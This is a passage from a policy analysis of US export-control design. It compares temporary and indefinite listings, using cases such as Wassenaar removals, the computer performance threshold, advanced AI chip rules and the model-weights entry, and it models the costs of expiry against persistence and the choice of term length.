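In May 2015, BIS moved both aircraft controls to ordinary codes. The same rule deleted the old fly-by-wire entries but left the wing-folding ones in place for about six months, until the epoxy rule that November. This was potentially more harmful than the biosensor delay. The old biosensor entry might have led a company to apply for a licence it did not need, whereas a company that relied on the wing-folding entry after its one-year term ended in July 2015 might have concluded that it could export the technology without a licence, although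 it still needed one under another code.

The geospatial entry has stayed in the table far longer, more than three years past its end date. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the table last checked for updates on June 25, 2026, still opens by stating that the government has identified the listed items as warranting control, which adds to the confusion. A careful reader would work out from the column of end dates that the control had probably ended, but a small exporter without an export lawyer might not, and could reasonably decide to avoid foreign sales altogether.

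Officials have no deadline for deleting an expired entry, and leaving one in place rarely causes them trouble. Expired entries can therefore remain for the same reasons that outdated controls do. Default expiry ends the legal restriction but not all of its practical effect, because exporters may keep obeying a control that no longer exists.

### What other states decided

Every time a regime is known to have made a decision, the United States followed it. Wassenaar agreed to control the two aircraft technologies and the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to control tritium targets, and the United States listed all three indefinitely. The Australia Group refused to control biosensors, and the United States let its control on them lapse.

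The rules did not require this. BIS could have given the biosensors an ordinary code that applied only in the United States, as it has for other products. For example, it kept certain microwave components under a separate code until Wassenaar members agreed in December 2013 to add them to the common list.

Officials may have followed each regime's decision, perhaps because they thought a control by one country would achieve little. Or the regimes and the American government may have been responding to the same facts. If foreign companies already sold good biosensors, the Australia Group would have had a reason to refuse the control and BIS a reason to drop it. The biosensor case slightly favours the first explanation, because the American departments had supported the control only a year earlier and could have extended it. But this is only one case, and BIS did not give its reasons.

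Six cases are too few to show how often temporary listings end. Only the biosensor listing is confirmed to have lapsed, but the total could be two or three, depending on what happened to the epoxy and the geospatial software. Counting the apparent gaps in the fly-by-wire and tritium controls as lapses would raise it further. The two aircraft listings are also not independent, since the same Wassenaar plenary settled both and the same US rule made both indefinite.

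There may have been other listings. In June 2013, BIS reserved four numbers under the technology code for a rule it had not yet published. It later used one for wing-folding technology. It is unclear whether BIS ever used the other three, though by November 2015 the epoxy was the only item left in the table.

The six cases are also weaker evidence about new technologies than they may seem, because two of the items, fly-by-wire source code and folding wings, were under older controls before they entered the series. Officials already had experience of restricting them and some idea of what a lasting control should cover. The other four listings appear to have controlled products that no existing entry covered. Of those four, only tritium targets are known to have ended up under an indefinite control, and they had an obvious connection to nuclear weapons and a regime devoted to nuclear exports.

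## How an indefinite listing is kept, changed and removed

Three of the six temporary listings became ordinary entries on the Commerce list. An ordinary entry stays until BIS publishes a rule that changes or deletes it. How hard an entry is to delete depends mainly on whether other countries have agreed to control the same item.

### Who has to agree to a removal

The United States can drop a control that it alone imposes without asking any other government. But it has committed itself to controlling every item on the Wassenaar lists, according to BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). A government that proposes to remove an item from those lists must get the other 41 members to agree.

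An item needs no vote to stay on the list. If 41 members want to remove it and one refuses, it stays, and it will still be there after next year's round of proposals unless the objector agrees to remove it.

The same veto can block a new entry, but members can still impose their own national controls, as several did in 2025. Members who fail to remove an item can only soften the control, by approving licences quickly or exempting more shipments from licensing.

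### Fluorinated silicone fluids

In December 2021, Wassenaar members agreed to stop controlling fluorinated silicone fluids. They relied on "extensive market research" submitted to the group, which showed that countries outside the arrangement had developed or acquired the expertise to produce the fluids over the previous two decades, so buyers no longer depended on the members. BIS removed the fluids from the Commerce list on February 24, 2023, making them EAR99.

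The research covers a period in which foreign producers caught up, but BIS does not give the year when they could first supply a determined buyer, so this control could have been pointless for a few years or for most of the two decades. In the scanner example, the foreign rival appeared on a known date, but real rivals usually emerge gradually. The companies that want an item removed probably have to collect the evidence themselves, so an item with few sellers may stay listed because the research would cost more than the lost sales.

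Members also accept evidence that a technology has become ordinary as a reason to loosen controls. The same American rule removed a control on technical data for four manufacturing processes. Members had left that control unchanged since 1996, while manufacturers had begun using the processes for products such as golf clubs and cars. For one type of semiconductor laser, members kept the control but raised the power limit from 15 to 25 watts, because much stronger lasers were on sale outside the group.

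BIS took 14 months, until February 2023, to put these removals into American law. Six months earlier, in August 2022, it had adopted four new controls from the same December 2021 meeting. This fits the one-way ratchet only loosely, because the February rule also contained some additions. The rule also deleted an entry for steel military helmets that had been empty since BIS moved the control elsewhere in 2014, so obsolete text can evidently remain under either default.

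### The computer performance threshold

A limit based on performance becomes stricter in practice if nobody changes it, because ordinary products, such as computers, improve until they reach it. Wassenaar members measure computers in weighted teraflops (one teraflop is a trillion calculations per second). The measure multiplies each processor's peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which suit heavy scientific work, and by 0.3 for all others, then adds the results. A machine built from non-vector processors would therefore reach a limit of 12.5 weighted teraflops at a combined peak speed of about 42 teraflops.

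BIS raised the limit from 12.5 to 16 weighted teraflops in 2017, after a Wassenaar decision. By 2021 the limit was 29, and manufacturers were again close to it. Some large commercial servers would probably have exceeded it once their makers fitted the newest processors. Banks, hospitals, genetics laboratories and others were also buying more database servers. Wassenaar members agreed that December to raise the limit to 70, which they expected to leave room for "a few years' growth".

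The change then had to go through a separate American procedure. Under a 1997 law, the president must report to Congress 60 days before raising the level at which computer exports to certain countries need a licence. The Secretary of Commerce, who now has this task, sent the report on January 13, 2023, and the new limit took effect on March 14. The mandatory wait accounts for only two of the 15 months between the Wassenaar decision and the American change.

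BIS expected the higher limit not to change the number of licence applications, since it only kept pace with the technology. This is a good reason to doubt that an indefinite control keeps the same effect when it is left alone. If the limit had stayed at 12.5, it would have covered a growing share of commercial servers without any official deciding that they were dangerous.

BIS also loosened a related rule, apparently without needing other members' agreement. A company in the United States may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee, but an exemption covers technology for computers below certain speed limits. On advice from industry groups, BIS raised one of those limits from 40 to 175 weighted teraflops. The change applied to technology used to develop or produce computers, and to employees from lower-risk countries. Such exemptions give a government some room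 to adjust a control that it cannot remove alone.

### Reviews without a deadline

Wassenaar members can propose changes in each annual round, but they don't have to justify each existing entry. American controls also continue whether or not anyone reviews them. When BIS (2023) revised its controls on advanced chips, a commenter asked it to publish the reasons for existing electronics and computer controls, or at least show them to its technical advisory committees. BIS replied that it tries to share such background with the committees, and that they and its own experts are "encouraged to take a fresh look at the controls on a regular basis".

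Congress had a chance to set a firmer rule in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1758 of the Act, as it appears in the U.S. Code, deals with "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that certain other controls do not already cover. It sets out this process:

1. Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify such technologies. They must consider what foreign countries are developing, how a control might affect American development, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. The public must have a chance to comment.
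2. Commerce sets suitable controls. With some exceptions, these must at least require a licence for countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo.
3. The State Department proposes the technology to the relevant multilateral regime.
4. If the regime has not listed it within three years of the proposal, the head of the responsible agency "may determine whether national security concerns warrant the continuation" of the American control.

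*The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, by the law firm Akin Gump, describes section 1758 as essentially codifying the 2012 process for temporary listings. The two are similar in that both give the government three years to win over other countries. But a temporary listing ends unless officials extend or replace it, whereas section 1758 does not state what happens if the agency head makes no decision. The better reading is that the control stays, because nothing in the section ends it, though one could argue that it needs a positive finding to continue.

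The three-year period is also easy to postpone, because it starts when the State Department makes its proposal, not when the control begins. In the scanner example, if the department made its proposal at the start of year 1, the question of whether to keep the control would come up at the end of year 3, just as the foreign rival appears. A careful agency would then drop the control, but a busy one could leave it in place through years 4 and 5, the same result as without the section.

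Commerce must report to Congress at least every 180 days on what it has done under the section. It also has a dedicated office that, according to BIS's *Emerging Technology Division*, assesses how mature each identified technology is, whether the United States leads in it, and whether foreign suppliers offer it. Those are the right facts for deciding whether to remove a control. But the required reports cover actions taken, so they could easily omit a control that Commerce has not acted on for years.

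The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the 2018 Act itself also has no expiration date, unlike earlier export control laws. This removed the risk of lapses like those of 1984 and 2001, along with the recurring deadline that had required Congress to reconsider the whole system.

### The advanced chip controls

BIS released its first controls on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022. They covered the chips, computers containing them, some of the equipment for making advanced chips, and certain uses, such as building supercomputers in China. None of the main controls had an end date. BIS issued them as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. It later argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment. It contrasted the interim final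 rule with its section 1758 rules, for which it had first published notices or proposals.

The comments still had some effect. BIS received 43 relevant submissions and issued a revised rule about a year later, effective November 17, 2023. The revised rule simplified the calculation that determines whether a chip needs a licence, and exempted some less powerful chips if the exporter notified BIS first. It also extended the licence requirement beyond China to many other countries that the United States considers a security or diversion risk, and to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials would normally approve applications for most of the newly covered countries.

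The 2023 rule had only one end date, for a temporary general licence that exempted certain transactions until the end of 2025. The relief would therefore expire by default, while the restriction would persist. BIS has used the same arrangement for its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, extending that rule's suspension by two months in November 2026.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions for close allies and others. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie concluded in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* that the earlier chip controls still applied.

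Another interim final rule, effective November 19, 2026, sets out the present controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an alert from a law firm, describes three main parts:

- The rule restores the earlier licence requirements for the groups of countries that the 2023 revision covered.
- It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report the shipments.
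- Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The data centre requirement partly closes a gap that officials had left open for almost 18 years, an example of how a decision not to control something also persists by default. BIS advised in January 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Chinese companies could therefore rent access to chips abroad that they could not import.

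The chip controls have been indefinite, but they have kept changing. Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a long-term expansion since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". This looks like the one-way ratchet, but officials also had a practical reason to expand the controls, because buyers kept finding ways around them. The case is weak evidence about neglect, since few export controls have had so much attention from officials, companies and Congress.

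### The model weights entry

The AI Diffusion Rule also created ECCN 4E091, an entry for the weights of the most powerful AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, another law firm's account, explains that the entry covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. BIS chose the amount of computing as a reasonable stand-in for a model's abilities. The entry applied only to closed weights, which a developer keeps private, and exporters needed a licence to send them to any destination.

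AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the regulatory text, which extended the control to weights that foreign companies produced abroad using certain advanced chips subject to American rules. The text also exempted companies based in listed friendly countries, provided they stored the weights securely and outside arms-embargoed countries.

The entry had no end date, but its threshold could rise without official action. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the entry did not cover a closed model trained with less computing than the most advanced model with published weights. If somebody had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 calculations, developers would not have needed a licence under this entry to export closed models trained with fewer. Raising the computer threshold required a decision by 42 governments and a report to Congress.

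This was a sensible way to keep an indefinite control current, but it addressed only one way a control can go out of date. The threshold would not have risen if a foreign company had developed an equally capable model and kept its weights private, or fallen if developers had learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

BIS never enforced the entry. These are the main dates:

| Date | What happened |
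|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | The rule took legal effect, but companies had 120 days from its publication on January 15 before they had to comply |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, and the head of BIS told staff not to enforce it |
| May 15, 2025 | The date on which most compliance would have begun |
| November 19, 2026 | A new rule deleted the entry |

The first date comes from the official BIS record (2025), and the 120-day period from the BIS announcement. Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) gives the two May dates. In May, BIS only stopped enforcing the rule and promised a formal notice later, though some accounts treat that announcement as the rule's withdrawal. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

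The formal repeal came in the same November 2026 rule that tightened access to chips. BIS (2026) announced that rule without mentioning model weights, and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. According to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, by the investment writer Michael Gayed (2026), the rule removed the entry, its licence requirement, the provision on weights produced abroad and the definition of "model weights".

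Gayed presents the rule as a major deregulation, while Morrison Foerster stresses the new restrictions. Much of the disagreement depends on what the rule is compared with. It is much looser than the January 2025 text, but tighter than what officials were enforcing the day before it took effect.

### Neglect and decision

The indefinite weights entry formally lasted 22 months, compared with 36 months for the temporary listing of geospatial AI software. The difference in practice was larger, because exporters had to obey the geospatial control for three years, while officials disowned the weights control before its compliance date. The indefinite control ended sooner because a new government decided to end it. How long an indefinite listing lasts therefore depends partly on who might want to remove it and who could stop them.

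| Change | Who had to agree | Time from decision to legal change |
|---|---|---|
| Silicone fluids removed | All Wassenaar members, then the US government | 14 months |
| Computer limit raised from 29 to 70 | All Wassenaar members, then the US government after a report to Congress | 15 months |
| Model weights entry removed | The US government alone | 18 months, though enforcement stopped at once |

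The formal repeal of the weights entry took longer than either change that needed 42 governments to agree, but the delay mattered much less to exporters because BIS could stop enforcing the rule with an announcement. However, the AI Diffusion Rule had also added some of BIS's earlier guidance to the regulations, and Morrison Foerster reports that companies spent those 18 months unsure which parts still applied.

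A Wassenaar listing would probably have made the weights control harder to drop, because the new administration would have had to persuade every other member or openly break a commitment to them. Agreement among states therefore protects a control against a change of government in a way that the lack of an end date does not. It can also keep a useless control in place for years, as it may have done with the silicone fluids.

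One case is weak evidence that indefinite controls are easy to remove, and this entry was unusually vulnerable. BIS issued the weights entry a week before a change of president, as part of a package whose worldwide chip licensing had angered companies and allied governments. The compliance period gave the new officials almost four months to act before anyone had to comply. They were also selective about what they discarded, and the 2026 rule kept an exemption for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the rules on foreign-made chips. A less conspicuous entry, issued on its own, might well have survived.

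The default still affected what the new officials had to do. If they had been too busy to look at the AI Diffusion Rule, companies would have had to start complying on May 15, 2025, and the weights control would have continued indefinitely. If BIS had instead used a one-year temporary listing, the control would have expired in January 2026 without any action from them.

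## Comparing the costs of the two defaults and setting the term

A one-year listing would also have ended the weights control if the new officials had wanted to keep it and been too busy to renew it. Which default is cheaper depends on how often each kind of failure happens and how much damage it does. A simple model compares them using five quantities:

- p is the chance that the control is stale at the end of its term.
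- S is the cost of keeping a stale control for another term.
- L is the cost of losing a warranted control for another term.
- a is the chance that the responsible body makes the right decision in time.
- r is the cost of a renewal, which is mostly staff time.

Under default persistence, harm occurs only if the control is stale and the body fails to remove it, so the expected loss is p(1−a)S. Under default expiry, harm occurs only if the control is still warranted and the body fails to renew it. The body also has to do the renewal work each term, which adds r, so the expected loss is (1−p)(1−a)L + r.

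Suppose that a control has a 40% chance of being stale, that keeping a stale control costs $10 million, that losing a warranted one costs $50 million, and that a renewal costs $0.5 million. Officials have a 70% chance of making the right decision in time under either default. The expected cost of persistence is then 0.4 × 0.3 × $10 million = $1.2 million, and the expected cost of expiry is 0.6 × 0.3 × $50 million + $0.5 million = $9.5 million. Persistence costs much less because the control is probably still needed and losing it would be the more expensive mistake.

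But a deadline may make officials more likely to act. If it raises their success rate under expiry to 98%, expiry costs 0.6 × 0.02 × 50 + 0.5 = 1.1 and narrowly wins. The break-even point is about 97.7%, so the deadline has to eliminate more than nine-tenths of the failures. Other values give quite different results:

| Case | Success rate under persistence | Success rate under expiry | Cost of persistence | Cost of expiry |
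|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, deadline has no effect | 70% | 70% | 1.2 | 9.5 |
| Deadline helps somewhat | 70% | 90% | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Deadline almost always works | 70% | 98% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Control is probably stale (p = 0.8), deadline helps somewhat | 70% | 90% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Stale control is the costlier mistake (S = 50, L = 10), deadline has no effect | 70% | 70% | 6.0 | 2.3 |

When losing a warranted control is much the worse mistake, the choice therefore depends mainly on whether deadlines make officials act.

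### Do deadlines make officials act?

American federal agencies missed over half of the deadlines that Congress set between 1995 and 2014, more than 1,400 in all, according to Sylvester (2024). In one extreme case, agencies were due to start rejecting non-compliant identity documents in May 2025, 17 years after the law's first compliance deadline. Bertelli and Doherty (2019) point out in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* that some agencies never issue the required rule. In the example, expiry would cost 15.5 if officials renewed only half of their warranted controls on time.

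That is probably too pessimistic. If an agency misses an expiry date, the control ends, and officials who fear blame for loosening controls have a strong reason to prevent that. Missing a deadline for writing a new rule usually leaves the old rules in place, and few people notice. In *Agency Delay*, the Congressional Research Service distinguishes between non-binding time frames, hard deadlines and deadlines with a penalty for the agency, and expects the choice among them to have a large effect on timeliness. For an agency that wants to keep a control, an expiry date works much like a deadline with a penalty.

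The effect may also vary with politics. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of American laws from 1995 to 2014, hypothesizes that deadlines spur agencies more when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. If so, a drafter cannot assume the success rate will stay the same after the next election.

Between 2014 and 2022, BIS had six deadlines to extend or replace temporary listings that it apparently wanted to keep, and it seems to have missed two. That success rate is close to the 70% at which persistence is clearly the better default, but six deadlines are too few for a firm estimate.

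Officials can also meet every deadline and still decide badly. An official who fears blame may renew everything, which prevents accidental lapses but keeps stale controls in force. The model doesn't include this risk. If b is the chance that officials renew a stale control, expiry costs a further p × b × S. In the case where expiry costs 0.1 less than persistence, a b of 2.5% cancels that advantage. If officials renewed every stale control, expiry would cost 5.1, more than four times as much as persistence. A drafter who wants expiry to work should therefore care at least as much about the quality of the review as about the date.

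### How long a mistake lasts

The model covers a single term, but a stale control can last for many. If officials have the same chance, a, of removing it each term, it lasts for (1−a)/a extra terms on average. At a 70% success rate, counting these extra terms raises the expected cost of persistence only from 1.2 to 1.7. But if officials rarely review an indefinite list and the success rate is 10%, a stale control lasts for nine extra terms on average and the expected cost is 36.

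Expiry could then cost less than persistence even if officials often missed the deadline. Suppose they renewed only half of the warranted controls on time and had a 50% chance of restoring a lapsed control in each later term. Expiry would cost 30.5 and persistence 36. This supports the old proposals to put end dates on long lists of ageing products, where neglect is the main problem.

Lapses can also be shorter than a full term. BIS extended the fly-by-wire listing 45 days late. If the harm from a lapse built up evenly over a year, that gap would have caused harm equal to about an eighth of L, or 6 in the example. But for source code, most of the harm could happen on the first day.

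### Losses that nobody can undo

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave economists a way to value decisions of this kind. In its model, restated in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), a landowner can develop or preserve a piece of land in each of two periods. The owner learns the future benefits of each choice only at the start of the second period. Development is irreversible, so only an owner who preserves the land now can choose again with better information.

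The advantage of being able to choose later is the difference between two averages:

E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

E means the expected value. The first term is the expected value if the owner waits, learns the facts and then makes the better choice. The second is the expected value if the owner commits now to whichever choice looks better on average. The difference is never negative, and it does not depend on the owner disliking risk. Environmental economists call it quasi-option value. Fisher shows that it is formally equivalent to the "real option" in the theory of business investment, where a firm that postpones building a factory can still build it once prices are clearer.

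Ending a control on a technology that can't be recalled once released is irreversible, like developing land. Suppose officials are 90% sure that a control is stale. Ending it would save 10 if they are right and cost 50 if they are wrong. The expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so if they had to decide once and for all, they would end it. But if a year of study would settle the question, they could keep the control for that year and then end it only if it proved stale, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting therefore makes sense if another year of the control costs less than the difference, 5, which is the value of the option to wait.

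This argument supports keeping a control only if officials learn in the meantime. Fisher states that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker expects to find out more. An agency that leaves a listing alone for ten years without studying it gets no option value in return for the lost sales. Waiting is also worth little if the government could reimpose the control without much loss, since it could then end the control now and restore it later if ending it proved to be a mistake.

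Irreversibility can also favour expiry. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate policy, where warming may be irreversible but society also cannot recover the money it spends on preventing it. Similarly, for technology controls, a leak that nobody can recall raises L, and a market that domestic firms never win back raises S. A restriction can also become nearly irreversible once officials and protected companies rely on it. If these effects raised S from 10 to 100 in the original example, persistence would cost 12 and expiry 9.5, even if the deadline had no effect on officials.

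The few measurements of option value vary widely. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but much less than ordinary valuation questions did, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. It also describes a small survey, of 158 people, about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. The compensation they wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. A drafter should probably start with reasonable estimates of S and L, then adjust them for irreversibility, rather than treat irreversibility as decisive.

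Legal scholars have applied the same reasoning to regulation. *The Stochastic Nature of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Lee) discusses Listokin's 2008 proposal to use real options in rulemaking and to treat reversible rules differently from irreversible ones. An agency risks less by trying a rule it can easily drop. *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation* (Spitzer and Talley, 2014) describes American judges' scepticism when financial regulators count experimentation, and the option to abandon a rule, in their cost-benefit analysis. An end date might make that option more believable, because the agency would have to act to keep the rule.

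### Temporary rules as a way to learn

The law professor Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that end dates help governments learn. He writes about laws passed by Congress, but most of his reasoning also applies to controls. He traces part of it to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the two-year limit on American army funding because it would force legislators to debate regularly whether they needed an army.

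Gersen mainly argues that deciding in stages lets policymakers use information that did not exist at the start. This is most useful when the first decision has a good chance of being wrong. When the first decision is probably right, a renewal takes effort, gives opponents an easy chance to end the policy, and adds little.

He also argues that people often overestimate a risk that is new or easy to picture, such as a plane crash, and press politicians to respond. Legislators may be unable to resist that pressure, and sometimes they should not resist it, because the danger may be real. A temporary law lets them act at once and put off a long-term commitment until the alarm has faded.

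Expiry dates can also discourage companies from misleading legislators. Companies often know more about their own products than legislators do, and they have reasons to hide what hurts their case. If they must come back for each renewal, legislators can punish those that misled them last time. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors release money in stages so that they can stop if a company disappoints.

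The extra work may also be smaller than it looks. Supporters of a permanent law must keep fending off attempts to repeal or amend it. Opponents of a three-year law have less reason to attack it in year 2, since they can wait for it to expire. Gersen concludes that neither form clearly takes more work overall. In the model, then, r should be the work of renewals minus whatever work the end date saves in such fights.

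Gersen's own test case gave these ideas only modest support. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress passed a three-year programme covering part of insurers' terrorism losses. Insurers had argued that terrorism was uniquely hard to insure, but the market for reinsurance (insurance bought by insurers) had already recovered significantly by the time the law passed. The industry had also spent years asking for similar help with natural disasters, though the hearings gave this little emphasis. Congress later renewed the programme with higher thresholds and a new end date. Gersen conceded that many of the potential benefits had not been realised and that the case was something of an embarrassment for his claim about honest disclosure. He still favoured a presumption that laws on newly recognised risks should be temporary.

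Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argued for the opposite presumption in most cases. She pointed out that Congress can repeal a law that has no end date, as it did in 2008 with a 1993 ban on travel to the United States by people with HIV. But that repeal took 15 years, so the example offers little reassurance to someone worried about stale controls.

Her doubts about learning are stronger. Legislators may ignore new evidence at the end date and follow their existing preferences or those of lobbyists. Gersen himself cites a hiring tax credit that Congress kept extending despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on employers. Repeated deadlines can also benefit lobbyists. Kysar quotes one on winning one-year extensions of tax breaks: "your client thinks you're a hero and they sign on for another year." Members of Congress benefit too, because grateful companies keep contributing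 to their campaigns.

Kysar also argues that people may underreact to new risks, rather than overreact as others claim, because they dismiss evidence that conflicts with their views, dislike giving up something they already have, and care more about immediate losses than later ones. Lawmakers fought for decades over regulating lead, asbestos and cigarettes. The first control on a new technology could therefore easily be too weak. An end date would still prompt officials to review it, but if they did nothing, the control would expire when it should have been strengthened.

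The two sides disagree less about emerging technologies than their general presumptions imply. Kysar's examples come mostly from tax, and she accepts that her presumption should be weaker for emergency or experimental laws. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, replied that her case was compelling for tax but she had applied it too broadly. Her argument about campaign money is weaker for an agency such as BIS, whose officials do not run for office, although exporters would still have reason to lobby at every renewal. Her argument about ignored evidence applies at least as well to agencies, since BIS can extend a temporary listing without reviewing the item again.

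Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, who discuss a temporary smoking ban in Champaign, list two other disadvantages of temporary law. People may have to pay to switch to the new rules and again to switch back, and lawmakers may write a temporary law less carefully. A company that set up a separate compliance system for a one-year listing would face the first problem. The geospatial AI listing may be an example of the second, since a developer could escape it by removing a graphical interface, although indefinite controls can be just as poorly defined.

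End dates also affect which controls a government adopts. Underhill and Ayres (2022) suggest that sunset clauses help lawmakers reach the compromises they need to pass a law. The model compares the same control under two defaults, but sometimes the alternative to a temporary control is no control. A supporter could then reasonably accept an end date, even if persistence did better in the model. The same effect also makes it easier to pass unjustified controls.

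### How long the term should be

The length of the term affects p, because a longer term gives a control more time to go stale. Suppose a control goes stale at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance that it is stale after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Adding up that chance over a term of T years gives the expected time that the control spends stale:

T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ

If λ is 0.5, a control stays useful for two years on average. The expected stale time is 0.21 years within a one-year term and 1.45 years within a three-year term. Tripling the term makes the stale time almost seven times as long.

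Officials may renew a control several times if its term is short, so a fair comparison has to follow the control until it finally ends. The table assumes that λ is 0.5 and that officials always renew a warranted control and always drop a stale one.

| Term | Chance of being stale by the end of a term | Expected stale time in one term | Average number of reviews before the control ends | Total expected stale time |
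|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22% | 0.06 years | 4.5 | 0.26 years |
| 1 year | 39% | 0.21 years | 2.5 | 0.54 years |
| 2 years | 63% | 0.74 years | 1.6 | 1.16 years |
| 3 years | 78% | 1.45 years | 1.3 | 1.86 years |
| 5 years | 92% | 3.16 years | 1.1 | 3.45 years |

Compared with a three-year term, a one-year term avoids about 1.3 years of staleness and requires about 1.25 more reviews. If each stale year costs 10, the shorter term is better unless a review costs more than about 10.5, far above the 0.5 in the example. The answer is less clear for a technology that changes slowly, because most annual reviews would find nothing to change. If λ is 0.1, so that a control stays useful for ten years on average, annual reviews are better than three-yearly ones only if each costs less than about 1.6.

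The risk of an accidental lapse is a reason not to make the term very short. Even if officials successfully renew warranted controls 98% of the time, each renewal has an expected loss of 0.02 × 50 = 1 from accidental lapses, plus 0.5 for the work. Together these losses roughly cancel the gain from cutting the term from a year to six months. The term should be longer if officials are less reliable.

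Kysar doubts that lawmakers can identify the right end date in advance, and nobody can observe λ directly. She cites a rule from Fagan that is easier to follow. Lawmakers set a shorter term when change is faster or uncertainty is greater, but weigh this against the cost of reviews and new legislation. Past changes to similar controls can also give a rough idea of how quickly a control goes out of date. The limit on computer exports rose at least twice in the six years after 2017, which suggests that a fixed limit on computing speed becomes outdated about once every three years.

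The constant rate is also a simplification. A new product may have no foreign rival for several years and then face a few at once. In that case, a long first term followed by shorter ones would work better than equal terms.

For controls that depend on other countries, the time a regime needs to adopt them may matter more than how quickly they become stale. A two-year term would have covered all three temporary US listings that became indefinite, and BIS would not have faced either of the dates it seems to have missed. With λ at 0.5, however, the expected stale time in each term would rise from 0.21 years to 0.74. A two-year term would also have kept the biosensor control in force for another year after the Australia Group refused to adopt it, unless BIS had ended it early.

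The expiration date deserves as much thought as the length of the term. If a listing ends in November, officials have to decide whether to renew it just before the December Wassenaar plenary, where they would learn whether other states will match the control. If it ends the following summer, they will already know and will have had time to act.

### What companies do as the date approaches

An end date can change behaviour well before it arrives. Gersen describes how people rush to use a temporary tax benefit before it disappears, and put off expensive changes if they expect a regulation to lapse. As a result, a temporary tax break looks more effective than a permanent one would be, while a temporary regulation looks less effective. Legislators may then make the wrong decision about whether to renew them.

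Export controls could produce either effect, depending on what is about to end. If the control itself is ending, exporters have a reason to wait. A company whose licence would take three months to arrive gains little by applying two months before the requirement lapses. Applications would fall, and officials might wrongly conclude that few foreign buyers want the item. Companies may also decide against training staff or buying screening software for a control that will end within months, which would make the control less effective while it lasts.

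Buyers have a reason to stockpile when an exemption or suspension is ending. The suspension of the rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies created this incentive, and BIS gave those affiliates more time to buy when it extended the suspension.

Uncertainty about renewal is itself costly. Kysar cites General Electric's 2007 annual report, which warned investors about a tax provision due to expire at the end of 2008. Congress had extended the provision all four previous times it was due to expire. Congress often renews such provisions late and backdates the renewal, so companies keep extra records in case a lapsed tax break comes back. Backdating would be much less useful for an export control, since it could not bring back anything companies had shipped during the gap.

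These problems take up a larger share of a short term than of a long one. If exporters start holding back three months before each end date, they hold back for a quarter of a one-year term but only a twelfth of a three-year term. This strengthens the case for longer terms where compliance requires a large investment or customers can easily postpone orders.

Officials could reduce the uncertainty by announcing renewals early. Kysar thinks this is unrealistic for Congress, which struggles to renew tax provisions even on time. It should be easier for an agency that can extend a listing by issuing a short notice. But the agency would have to base its decision on slightly older information, and if it announced early that a control was ending, exporters would know exactly how long to wait.

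## How often an expiry date ends a control

In the cost model, expiry works badly if officials renew stale controls. Nobody seems to have measured how often they do this with export controls, because someone would have to judge independently whether each renewed control was still worth having. Renewal rates are easier to find. The best figures come from anti-dumping duties, which are import taxes that a government can impose when foreign companies sell goods in its market below their normal price and injure its own producers.

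### Import duties before and after 1995

Until 1995, no general international rule limited how long these duties could last. According to a 2005 paper from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes such duties, 32 American duties from before 1980 were still in force at the end of 1994, and officials had never gone back to check on the industries those duties protected. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that took effect in 1995 required governments to end each duty within five years, unless a review found that dumping and injury would probably continue or return. The rule also covered duties already in force, so many old ones came up for review at about the same time.

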